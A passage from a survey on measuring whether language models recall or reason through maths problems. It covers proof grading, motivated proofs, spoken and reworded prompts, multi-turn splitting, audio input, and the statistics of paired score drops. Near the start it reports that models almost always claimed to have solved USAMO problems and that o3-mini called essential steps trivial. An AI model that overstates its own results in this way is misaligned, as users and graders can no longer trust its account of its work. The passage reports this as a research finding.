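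USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the need for proofs explains only part of the gap. The mistakes are more informative than the gap. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and o3-mini often called essential steps trivial. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the conditions but then gave 2 as its final answer, apparently because it had been trained to end with a single number.

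Newer models have closed the gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 41 points out of 42. The 340 human contestants had a median score of 6 and a top score of 35, according to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that official graders gave 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than the gold medal required. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) grades the same six problems more strictly, giving 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof, and reports that Claude Fable 5 solved all six.

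These contests took place after the models were trained, so current models can evidently write complete olympiad proofs without a published solution to copy. A terse solution is still useful when a test builder has to use old problems.

### Human and automatic graders

Proof scores depend on the grading, and experts do not always agree. In Ma and colleagues' study, two experts' marks were within one point of each other for 87.5% of the proofs that more than one person graded. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors worth a chosen number of points into correct USAMO solutions. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 resulting solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Agreement can be much lower on coursework. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that two experts gave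 identical marks to only 32.3% of 65 answers.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help an automatic grader. The table gives the average error on the 7-point scale, with the average overmarking or undermarking in brackets.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
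| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The grading scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did, which is a good reason to expand a terse solution into separate claims. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all of these graders give higher marks, but only o3 became more accurate. Part of the scheme's benefit comes from sharing the experts' conventions, since the experts had used the same schemes and o3's marks moved further from the experts' marks when the team gave it a different one.

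A grading scheme doesn't make a weak grader reliable. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a scheme and a verified solution, and two of them inflated the scores by up to a factor of 22. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but, relative to those marks, gave answers from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than other answers. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, also finds inflated grades, but almost no bias towards the grader's model family. Luong and colleagues had an automatic proof grader but relied on human experts for their main results.

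A reference solution can also make a grader too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model sometimes lowered a student's mark because the approach differed from the instructor's. One remedy is to tell the grader that other approaches are acceptable. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", and the one in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the grader not to require the same order, lemmas or technique. Flexible instructions work best with strong graders. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 marked more accurately with them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when told to follow the marking scheme strictly.

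Pass-or-fail grading can be inexpensive. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open models agree with human verdicts as well as frontier models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous verdict lets fewer bad proofs pass but rejects more good ones. Before relying on any automatic grader, a builder can borrow Ospanov and colleagues' method by deleting from a full solution the reason why 21 and 22 fail and checking whether the grader takes off two points.

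### Explaining where the steps come from

A proof can justify every step, as a marking scheme requires, without showing how anyone found it. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on GHOSTS, argue that mathematicians condense their proofs for publication, partly because journals limit pages, and so leave out the reasoning that led to them. They propose asking models for "motivated proofs", the mathematician George Pólya's term for proofs that show where each step comes from.

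One of their examples concerns an element x of a commutative ring with xʳ = 0. (In a commutative ring you can add, subtract and multiply much as with whole numbers.) The task is to prove that 1 + x has an inverse, meaning something that multiplies with it to give 1. A textbook would typically name

1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹

and multiply out. A motivated proof starts with unknown coefficients, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and requires the product with 1 + x to equal 1. This forces a₀ = 1 and makes each later coefficient the negative of the one before. The sum can stop at xʳ⁻¹ because all higher powers are zero.

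The blackboard problem also has a motivated proof. The claim x ≥ 1/n is equivalent to 1/x ≤ n, and n is the sum of the reciprocals of n ones, so it is natural to ask whether a move can ever increase that sum. A terse solution would give this step without the motivation.

Frieder, Bayer and their colleagues suggest that a model that can write motivated proofs is less likely to be blindly recalling its training data, since most published proofs are not motivated. In a small trial with five elementary theorems, o1-preview and Llama 3.2-90B often produced what the team calls pseudo-motivation. One task was to give a motivated proof of Cantor's theorem, which states that no function from a set to the collection of its subsets can reach every subset. o1-preview wrote that "an important question arises" and then asked exactly the question that reveals the proof. Llama made two contradictory claims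 and still arrived at the standard construction, which suggests that it had memorized that construction.

Judging such proofs is also difficult. When the two models had to decide whether a proof was motivated, o1-preview was right in 52 of 54 attempts. Llama wrongly accepted machine-written proofs that lacked motivation in 12 of 15 attempts, perhaps because the proofs were long and chatty. A failure on this kind of test is more informative than a success, because bad reasons for a correct construction are a fairly clear sign of recall, whereas a stronger model could remember the construction and work out good reasons for it afterwards.

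## Asking in the style of spoken mathematics

A test builder can also ask for well-known mathematics the way people do aloud. The GHOSTS label "spoken dialogue" covers 78 short prompts of this kind, mostly about topology and functional analysis, the study of spaces whose points are often functions. In 30 of them the model has to give a definition, in another 30 it has to name an object from a description, and in the remaining 18 it has to outline the proof of a named theorem. An example of a naming question would be "What do you call a space in which every open cover has a finite subcover?", to which the answer is "compact".

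Frieder and colleagues typed every prompt, opened a new session for each one and asked no follow-up questions, so the prompts resemble an oral examination only in their wording.

### Unusual wording, familiar content

ChatGPT did best at naming objects from their descriptions, with an average score of 4.30 on only 30 prompts. The margin of error is about 0.4, so chance is unlikely to explain why this score is higher than its overall average. Frieder and colleagues consider this the easiest part of GHOSTS mathematically, because finding a name takes no logical thinking.

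The new wording was no barrier to recall, because a model that has learned what "compact" means only has to recognise the description.

The proof outlines revealed a little more. ChatGPT showed a basic grasp of almost all the theorems but made mistakes when stating them. When asked which other results a proof needs, it usually listed far too many, occasionally including ones that follow only from the theorem itself. For example, a proof of the open mapping theorem from the closed graph theorem would be circular if, as in many textbooks, the closed graph theorem is derived from the open mapping theorem.

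Some mistakes arose because the prompts were short. In functional analysis a distribution is a kind of generalised function, but ChatGPT strongly favoured the meaning from probability theory. It also took "closed" to mean "algebraically closed", a term from algebra, when the question was about topology. In an oral examination both people know what the course is about, but ChatGPT had no such context. A mathematician asked the same question without context might also have picked the wrong meaning, so these errors are weak evidence about ChatGPT's knowledge. Adding "in topology" to the question about "closed" would have removed the ambiguity without giving away the definition.

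### Four changes under one label

"Spoken style" can combine four changes, each of which may lower a score for its own reasons:

- informal wording
- missing information
- delivery over several turns
- actual audio

The running example shows how to make some of these changes while keeping the answer, 23, the same. In textbook form, the problem is to find the smallest integer above 1 that is relatively prime to the product of the first 20 positive integers. As an oral question, it might be, "Say I multiply all the whole numbers from one to twenty together. What's the smallest whole number above one that has no factor in common with that, apart from one?"

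Speech is imprecise, so the builder has to check the possible readings. Whether "from one to twenty" includes 20 makes no difference here, because leaving out 20 doesn't remove any prime from the product. With "from one to nineteen", the answer is 23 if 19 is included and 19 if it isn't. "The first twenty numbers" is a more serious problem, because a listener who counts from zero gets a product of zero. Every integer above 1 shares a factor with zero, so the question then has no answer.

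In a three-turn exchange, the user could first say, "I'm looking for the smallest positive whole number that's relatively prime to a certain product." The second message explains that the product is one times two times three and so on, up to twenty. The third adds that the number has to be bigger than one. The final answer is 23, but before the third message the correct answer is 1, which is relatively prime to everything, and a grader should not penalise a model for giving it. A reply of 23 to the first message, which doesn't mention 20, would be a strong sign that the model is recalling the problem.

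### Changing the wording

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) changed the wording of problems but kept the numbers and answers the same. They took 130 high-school competition problems, half of them from MATH, and had Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write two new versions of every problem, with a new story, new sentences and a new variable name. They checked all 520 versions by hand and tested 34 models, the newest of which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

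| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.4 | 24.2 | +2.8 |

Of the 34 models, 28 did worse on the reworded problems and six did better. Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance, since a score of 85% on 130 problems has a margin of error of about six points. A drop in 28 of 34 models looks more convincing, but all the models answered the same problems, so a few bad rewordings could have lowered most of the scores.

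The paper's main illustration is one of those bad rewordings. In the original, two people walk 16 and 12 dogs. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether the first took on 4x more dogs or took over x of the second's, so

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

and x = 5. In the new version Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give y of his signed copies to Alice. But signed copies don't add to her first editions (unless they happen to be both). Read literally, the condition is

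(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

which gives y = 8. The reference answer is still 5, so a model that read the new story carefully could lose the mark for it.

There is also little sign that the models lost points because they had relied on remembering the original problems. If they had, they should have lost more on the MATH half of the problems, which is probably better known. But the two models with the largest overall losses lost less on MATH. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost about 5 points on MATH and 18 on the other competition problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost 8 and 11. This isn't decisive, because the other problems are also public and are harder. The rewordings also read like textbook problems about something else, rather than like speech.

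In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) tested both models and students on 25 combinatorics problems, each written in five forms, including the usual textbook wording, a technical version and a story. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four models, solved 82% in textbook wording, 94% in technical language and 70% as stories. The 24-point gap between technical language and stories was statistically significant. Thirty-five Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 each got one form of every problem. The best 25 of them solved 78% in textbook wording, 63% in technical language and 74% as stories, and none of the differences between forms was significant for the students.

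The stories contained irrelevant details as well as informal language, and either or both could explain GPT-4's lower score on them. The students' 74% shows that most of the stories still conveyed the problem. GPT-4 did best on the form with the stock phrases of textbooks and lectures. Nikolaiev and colleagues suspect that this form resembles its training data, so everyday storytelling was probably less familiar to GPT-4 than technical prose.

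The students' results also cast doubt on one question. It asks in how many ways three girls can share nine white pearls, and the answer is 55. The technical version describes drawing nine times from an urn with three numbered balls, returning the ball each time, and asks how many distinct sets of balls are possible. All five students whose answers counted wrongly answered 3⁹, the number of possible sequences. Nikolaiev and colleagues say that the students overlooked the word "distinct". But a set, strictly speaking, ignores repeats, which would make the answer 7. GPT-4 gave the intended 55 every time, perhaps because its training data included the stock problem.

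### Splitting a problem across turns

Models lose far more accuracy when the information arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for six kinds of task into fragments, using GSM8K for the math problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one fragment at a time.

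Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so the researchers included a control that put all the fragments into one message as a list. They tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics problems for seven models.

| Model | Original problem | Fragments in one list | Fragments over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 67.3 |
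| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 37.4 |

The list made hardly any difference, so the rewording cannot explain the losses of 15 to 28 points in the last column. Laban and Hayashi found that models often gave a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer when new facts arrived.

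Another experiment supports this explanation. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated everything it had said in a single message. Across four kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the model received only the list, with no conversation before it. Since the final message contained everything in the list, the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining gap of about 14 points.

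The models could still solve the problems. Across all tasks, their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Anyone who tests spoken-style exchanges therefore needs to run each one several times. The newest models in the experiment were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models from late 2026 may well do better.

The scoring rule is weak as a test of recall because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. A model that replied "five hours" to the opening question would have received full marks, although the question didn't contain enough information to work that out. Test builders should instead record when the answer first appears, and separately count correct answers that come before the facts they depend on. Some of these will be lucky guesses, especially if the answer is a small number, but it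 would suggest recall if they were more common on well-known problems than on new ones.

### Formulas in words and problems in audio

Formulas lose some of their structure when people say them aloud. "The magnitude of z minus w" can mean |z − w| or |z| − w, which are 2 and −2 if z is 3 and w is 5. In *Towards Spoken Mathematical Reasoning*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o put 100 random MATH problems into spoken words, and human annotators judged 32 of them potentially ambiguous. A common difficulty is telling where a square root ends.

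The researchers behind the Spoken-MQA benchmark used GPT-4o to flag ambiguous wordings, discarded those and checked the rest by hand until they had 500 MATH problems. They gave five open models each problem in three forms: the original text with LaTeX formulas, the same problem in words, and a speech-recognition program's transcript of a synthetic voice reading those words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

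| Model | Original text | In words | Transcript of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.0 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 69.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0 | 52.2 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 53.6 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 43.4 | 36.4 |

These models scored 2 to 10 points lower when the formulas were put into words, and another 6 to 12 points lower on the transcript. Wei and colleagues conclude that language models are strongly biased towards symbolic notation. The middle column supports a milder version of this claim, but the further losses come from speech recognition, which can garble a formula before the language model receives it.

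Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete more than half of MATH-500 from partial text, still solved 83.8% of these problems when they were phrased in words. The experiment does not show whether the model can use what it has stored when the formulas look different or can solve most of the problems without it.

Models that take audio directly don't need a transcript. The strongest one in the study, GPT-4o-audio, scored 67.6% on the same 500 problems. Most of the open models did much worse, but there are no scores for them on the text versions of these problems, so the effect of audio is hard to isolate.

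*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap on its benchmark, VERA. The mathematics part of VERA has 115 AIME problems from 2020 to 2025. A language model rewrote them for speech, and a synthetic voice read them aloud in about 44 seconds each. GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model, solved 6.1% of them, while GPT-5 solved 74.8% in text.

Audio is only one of several differences between these two systems. GPT-realtime has to start speaking within seconds, while GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o, an older model without that kind of reasoning, scored 10.4% in text, not much better than GPT-realtime. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of voice.

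The researchers also built a system that transcribes the question, passes it to GPT-5 and has a faster model narrate the solution. It scored 59.1%, 15.7 points below GPT-5 answering in text, so it kept most of GPT-5's accuracy. They attribute much of the gap to the narrating model, but some of it may be ordinary variation, since GPT-5 in text scored 11.3 points lower when set to think harder.

VERA has a more serious problem as a test of recall. GPT-5 and the other text models could search the web, where solutions to old AIME problems are easy to find, but GPT-realtime could not. Some of the 74.8% may therefore come from solutions found online rather than from reasoning or recall.

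Newer work suggests that the performance gap between text and speech input depends on both the task and the system. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an average gap of 3.1% on ordinary benchmarks and 19.7% on ones that need more reasoning. A new design, TextPro-SLM, had the smallest average gap on both kinds of benchmark.

None of these experiments shows how models handle mathematics as people really speak it. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) finds that research on spoken reasoning mainly uses written benchmarks, such as GSM8K, read aloud by a synthetic voice. Spoken-MQA includes human recordings, but only for short calculations such as 37.67 minus 75.7.

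### Writing and checking the prompts

Prompts meant to sound like speech should be based on recordings of people talking. One way is to show a problem to several mathematicians or students, take it away, and record each of them asking a colleague to solve it. The recordings will contain unfinished sentences, vague references such as "all that multiplied together", and conditions the speaker remembers only at the end. Automatic rewriting tends to leave these out. The instructions for VERA, for example, are to write numbers as words and use openings such as "Can you help me figure out", which mostly produces polite written questions.

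The next step is to check that people recover the same problem. As with changed problems, several people should solve each item, but here they should first write down the question as they understand it in ordinary notation. Nikolaiev and colleagues collected only short answers, so it is hard to tell whether a student misread the urn problem or miscounted. People should get the same format as the model, either a recording or a transcript, because a pause can show where a square root ends, and a transcript may leave it out.

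Each item then needs several versions so that the four changes don't get mixed up:

| Version | Compare with | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken wording, typed in one message | Textbook wording | Informal wording |
| Spoken wording with a necessary fact left out | Complete spoken wording | Missing information |
| Spoken wording over three messages | The same words in one message | Delivery over several turns |
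| Recording of the spoken wording | The same words typed | Audio |

If a necessary fact is missing and can't be inferred from the prompt, the model should ask for it, so the grader should give credit for appropriate questions as well as answers.

Finally, each item needs follow-up questions that the model has to work out. The builder should write them in advance, as with questions about omitted proof steps. After asking what "closed" means in topology, an examiner could define a space with points a, b and c whose open sets are the empty set, {a}, {a, b} and the whole space, and ask for the closed sets. A set is closed if the points outside it form an open set, so the closed sets are the whole space, {b, c}, {c} and the empty set. After asking for an outline of a named theorem's proof, the examiner could ask which step fails without a particular assumption.

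In the running example, a good follow-up is, "What's the smallest whole number that does share a factor with the product, apart from one, but doesn't divide it?" The answer is 46, which is 2 × 23. Every smaller number either divides the product or, like 23, is a prime that shares no factor with it. A model that replies 23 or 29 has probably gone back to looking for the next prime.

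## Separating memory from other causes of a score drop

A model can score lower on variants than on source problems even if it has memorised nothing. Losing access to memory is one of six possible causes, and each of the other five has a control that measures or removes it. The examples in the table come from the relatively-prime problem, whose answer is 23, and its variants.

| Cause of the drop | Example | Control |
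|---|---|---|
| Lost access to memory | The model has stored the problem with its answer but does not recognise the "trelvish" version | Compare problems the model has seen with ones it has not |
| Extra work of an unfamiliar form | The model loses track of what "trelvish" means | Make the same change to problems the model cannot have seen |
| Changed difficulty | Asking for a composite number adds a step | Give both versions to people |
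| Grading fault | The grader rejects a correct proof because its terms differ from the reference solution's | Use a grader that is indifferent to form |
| Refusals and cut-off answers | A safety filter blocks scrambled text | Count them separately from wrong answers |
| Chance | The model slips on a problem it usually solves | Run the original problems again |

A rewrite can lower scores by making questions harder, but researchers often attribute the whole drop to memory. *RepoReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about code, tested seven models on predicting program outputs before and after a rewrite that changed the inputs and outputs. First-attempt accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points for every model, and the paper concludes that all of them rely partly on memorisation. They may well do so, but the new outputs may also have been harder to predict. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely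 Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) states the assumption behind attributing the drop to memory, which is that a model that has the skill but hasn't memorised the answer performs equally well on the original wording and on a paraphrase.

### A grader that ignores names

In ALIAS, Bisharat and colleagues tested the corresponding assumption for renaming. They used TLA+, a language for specifying how a computer system may behave. In each of 111 tasks, a model reads an English description of a system and writes a specification, which a model checker then tests. The team gave the variables, constants and operations random new names, and had each model write five specifications per task in each condition. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2% and GPT-5's from 9.2% to 7.0%. Opus did worse on 18 tasks and better on two, so its drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

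Most of the drop came from the grading, so it doesn't show that Opus owed about a third of its correct answers to memory. The model checker looks up properties by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description leaves out at least one name that the checker needs. One task describes a barrier, a point where computer processes wait until all of them have arrived. The grading file lists properties called TypeOK and BarrierProperty, and the description mentions neither. A model might guess TypeOK, a common convention in TLA+, but after renaming, the file lists Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which no model could guess.

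On the 78 tasks with a missing name, Opus's score fell from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, and the 95% interval for that drop runs from −2.4 to 18.2 points.

The team therefore built a second grader that compares behaviour. It matches the variables in the model's specification with those in the reference solution, whatever their names, and checks that both specifications allow exactly the same behaviour. This grader accepted all 90 of the renamed reference solutions it could handle and rejected all 105 faulty copies the team made to test it. The table shows Opus's scores on those 90 tasks, in per cent.

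| Grader | Original | Renamed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 31.8 | 21.3 | 10.4 (4.7 to 16.9) |
| By behaviour | 38.4 | 35.3 | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |

GPT-5's drop on the same tasks shrank from 2.4 points to 0.0, but it solved only 10.9% of them in either condition, so its score had little room to fall. On the barrier task, all five of Opus's renamed specifications failed when checked by name but passed when checked by behaviour.

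The second grader also makes mistakes, such as rejecting outputs that used TRUE and FALSE where the reference used 1 and 0. If an output counts as correct when either grader accepts it, Opus's drop is 5.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 10.2. That rule is too generous because the name-based grader accepts some specifications that describe the wrong behaviour, but a real loss of a few points is still quite possible.

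Mathematics tests can have the same fault if a Lean checker requires a theorem to have a fixed name, or if a language model grades a proof about "monument" and "daybreak" against a reference solution about r and h. A test builder can check a grader by giving it the same correct solution in both sets of names and confirming that both versions get the same mark.

### Seen and unseen tasks

The remaining 3.1 points could come from memory or from the extra work of using new names. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks Opus had seen in training, and a completion test did not help much. Given the start of each published file, Opus continued 46 of the 111 with at least 50 tokens in a row identical to the real text. But TLA+ files share a lot of standard text, and Opus also did this for 25 of the renamed copies, which no model could have seen. Under the name-based grader, scores fell by 8.7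 points on the 46 tasks and 11.1 on the other 65, so renaming did not cause a larger drop on the files that Opus could continue.

Bisharat and colleagues therefore controlled the exposure themselves. They trained two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 292 tasks outside the test set. They added a random half of the test tasks to the first copy's training data and the other half to the second's, and trained each copy on its data three times. For every test task, only one copy had seen it in this training.

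The team then computed the difference in differences, which is the drop on seen tasks minus the drop on unseen ones:

DiD = (1/n) Σ [(c_s − r_s)_seen − (c_s − r_s)_unseen].

Here n is the number of tasks, c_s is the share of correct answers to task s in its original form, and r_s is the share after renaming. If new names cause the same extra work on seen and unseen tasks, the subtraction removes the effect of that work and leaves the part of the score drop due to memory.

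Graded by behaviour, renaming cost Qwen 4.9 points on unseen tasks and about 8.2 on seen ones. The difference is

8.2 − 4.9 = 3.3 points.

So memory of the added training can account for only about 3.3 of the 8.2 points, and even that is uncertain, since the interval runs from −0.2 to 7.3. A tester with only the seen tasks would have overestimated the effect of memory by a factor of about 2.5.

The team repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model from Google. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

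| Tasks | Original | Renamed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 22.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Not seen in training | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Difference | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The interval for the 3.6-point difference also includes zero, running from −0.9 to 8.2. Part of the difference may reflect Gemma's higher starting score on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, Gemma lost about 9% of its correct answers. If new names removed the same share on seen tasks, the loss there would be about 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 on unseen tasks. That would produce a difference of 0.7 points without any loss of memory.

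The "unseen" tasks also come from public GitHub repositories, so the original training data of both models may have included some of them. Memory from that training could explain a small part of the 4.9 points that Qwen lost on unseen tasks after renaming.

The models had certainly stored something from the tasks they were trained on. The team measured the average log probability per token that each copy assigned to the reference solutions. Training on a task raised this figure by 0.34 for Qwen with the original names, but by only 0.18 with new names. The gain was smaller with new names on all 110 tasks measured. It was also smaller for the tokens that renaming had left unchanged, so the new names had disrupted the model's memory of the surrounding text too. Counting correct answers was not sensitive enough to show this clearly with 90 tasks and low scores.

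The exposure was also stronger than a typical leak, because the models trained on each solution together with the description used in the test. When Qwen trained on the raw files alone, its accuracy on seen tasks rose by only 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Someone testing an open model on mathematics can use the same design, with source problems and their solutions as the added training data. For a closed model, the tester can use problems from competitions held after its release as the unseen set. If renaming lowers a model's score from 90% to 80% on old problems and from 70% to 64% on new ones, the difference in differences is 10 − 6 = 4 points. The two sets should be similar in subject and difficulty, since renaming may lower scores more on hard problems or on ones built around a technical term.

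Khouja and colleagues respelled five unpublished linguistics problems, which served as an unseen set of this kind. Scores on them fell by about as much as on the older problems, though five is a small sample.

### Human solvers

Testing people on an altered problem can show whether the change made it harder for a solver who has not memorised the original. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 well-known riddles so that the obvious answer became correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

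Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The researchers also gave six riddles each to 100 adults, who scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. People found the altered riddles easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' drop. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

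The same study suggests that memory can lower the score on altered riddles as well as raise it on the originals. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could sometimes continue it almost word for word. They were more accurate on the riddles they could continue, but less accurate on the altered versions of those riddles. The 34-point drop therefore probably includes both effects and overstates how much memory inflated the original score. Memory could lower a mathematics score in the same way if a model that has memorized the answer 23 gives it in response to the question about composite numbers.

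Human controls cannot detect every cause of difficulty, because models and people do not struggle with all the same things. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared them on deliberately obscured computer code. Among the reasoning models, the correlation between human and model accuracy across tasks was only 0.30 to 0.47. The strongest models did better than people, but their performance collapsed under low token limits, which people do not face.

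Respelling may also break words into awkward tokens, a difficulty that people do not share and that testers can check for separately. Khouja and colleagues did this by giving the open model Aya-23-35B the linguistics problems with every letter as its own token. Its score on the respelled problems fell from 0.050 to 0.035 out of 1. But the model scored below 0.09 even on the original problems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

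### Repeated runs of the original

A model that solves a problem once may fail the same problem the next time. This matters most when a test includes only problems the model has already solved. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) renamed the reverse-engineering challenges each model had solved and let it try them once more. In these challenges, an AI agent examines a compiled program to find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-5 solved 70% of the renamed challenges from NYU-CTF, the harder of two collections.

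The starting score in this design is 100% by construction, so ordinary variation between attempts can only lower it, as with PutnamGAP's capability-loss rate. Benkraouda and colleagues acknowledge that each score comes from a single attempt. Without a second run of the unchanged challenges, nobody can tell how much of the 30-point drop is due to the new names.

Their check for memorisation gives another reason to doubt that the drops came mainly from lost memory of the flags. They gave each model only a description of each challenge, without the program, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the flags exactly on the easier collection, picoCTF, while no model reproduced any on NYU-CTF. If lost memory were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on picoCTF, but renaming lowered them by at most 5 points there and by up to 30 on NYU-CTF. Models probably solve the harder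 NYU-CTF challenges less reliably, and that alone could produce this pattern.

A tester should therefore rerun all the original problems, including the ones the model missed the first time, with the same settings and number of attempts used for the variants.

### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a model attempts 100 source problems and one variant of each. It solves 14 problems only in the original form and 8 only as variants. Its score drops by (14 − 8)/100, or 6 percentage points.

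With n pairs, b solved only in the original form and c solved only as variants, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Here the square root is √21.64, or about 4.65, which gives a margin of 9.1 points. The interval therefore runs from about −3 to 15, so the result is compatible with no drop and with a drop more than twice the 6 points observed. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions, b is 140 and c is 80. The drop is still 6 points, but the interval narrows to about 3 to 9.

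If those proportions are true, a test with 100 pairs has about a 25% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. For an 80% chance, the tester needs about 470 pairs, or almost 16 years of AIME problems.

Pairing each variant with its source problem narrows the margin of error on the score drop. Suppose the model in the example scored 70% on the original problems and 64% on the variants, and solved 56 problems in both forms. The margin on the 6-point drop would be 9 points with pairing, but 13 points if the tester treated the scores as results on two unrelated sets of 100 problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends paired comparisons, with intervals reported for the differences.

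More attempts at each problem help too, up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. If P is the variance from the answers and D the variance from the questions, the standard error of a paired difference with k attempts per question is

√((D + P/k)/n).

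More attempts shrink only the part that contains P. In comparisons between models on MATH-500, Wang found that the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. If that ratio is exactly half, making ten attempts per problem instead of one cuts the total margin by 47%, and making a hundred cuts it by 54%. After about ten attempts, adding problems is a much better use of money. The proportions may differ when one model attempts two versions of a problem, so a tester should estimate them from a pilot run.

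If each source problem has several variants, as in GSM-Symbolic, the tester should first average the results for each source problem and then compute the confidence interval across source problems.

A drop may be real even if its interval includes zero. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models in GSM-Symbolic, but with only 100 source questions they could easily have missed a real one. To claim that a change has no important effect, a tester should choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Bisharat and colleagues did this with a margin of 5 points. GPT-5 passed because its 90% interval, the usual choice for such a test, ran from −2.9 to 2.9, although 5 points is almost half of a score of 10.9%.

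### Four forms of each problem

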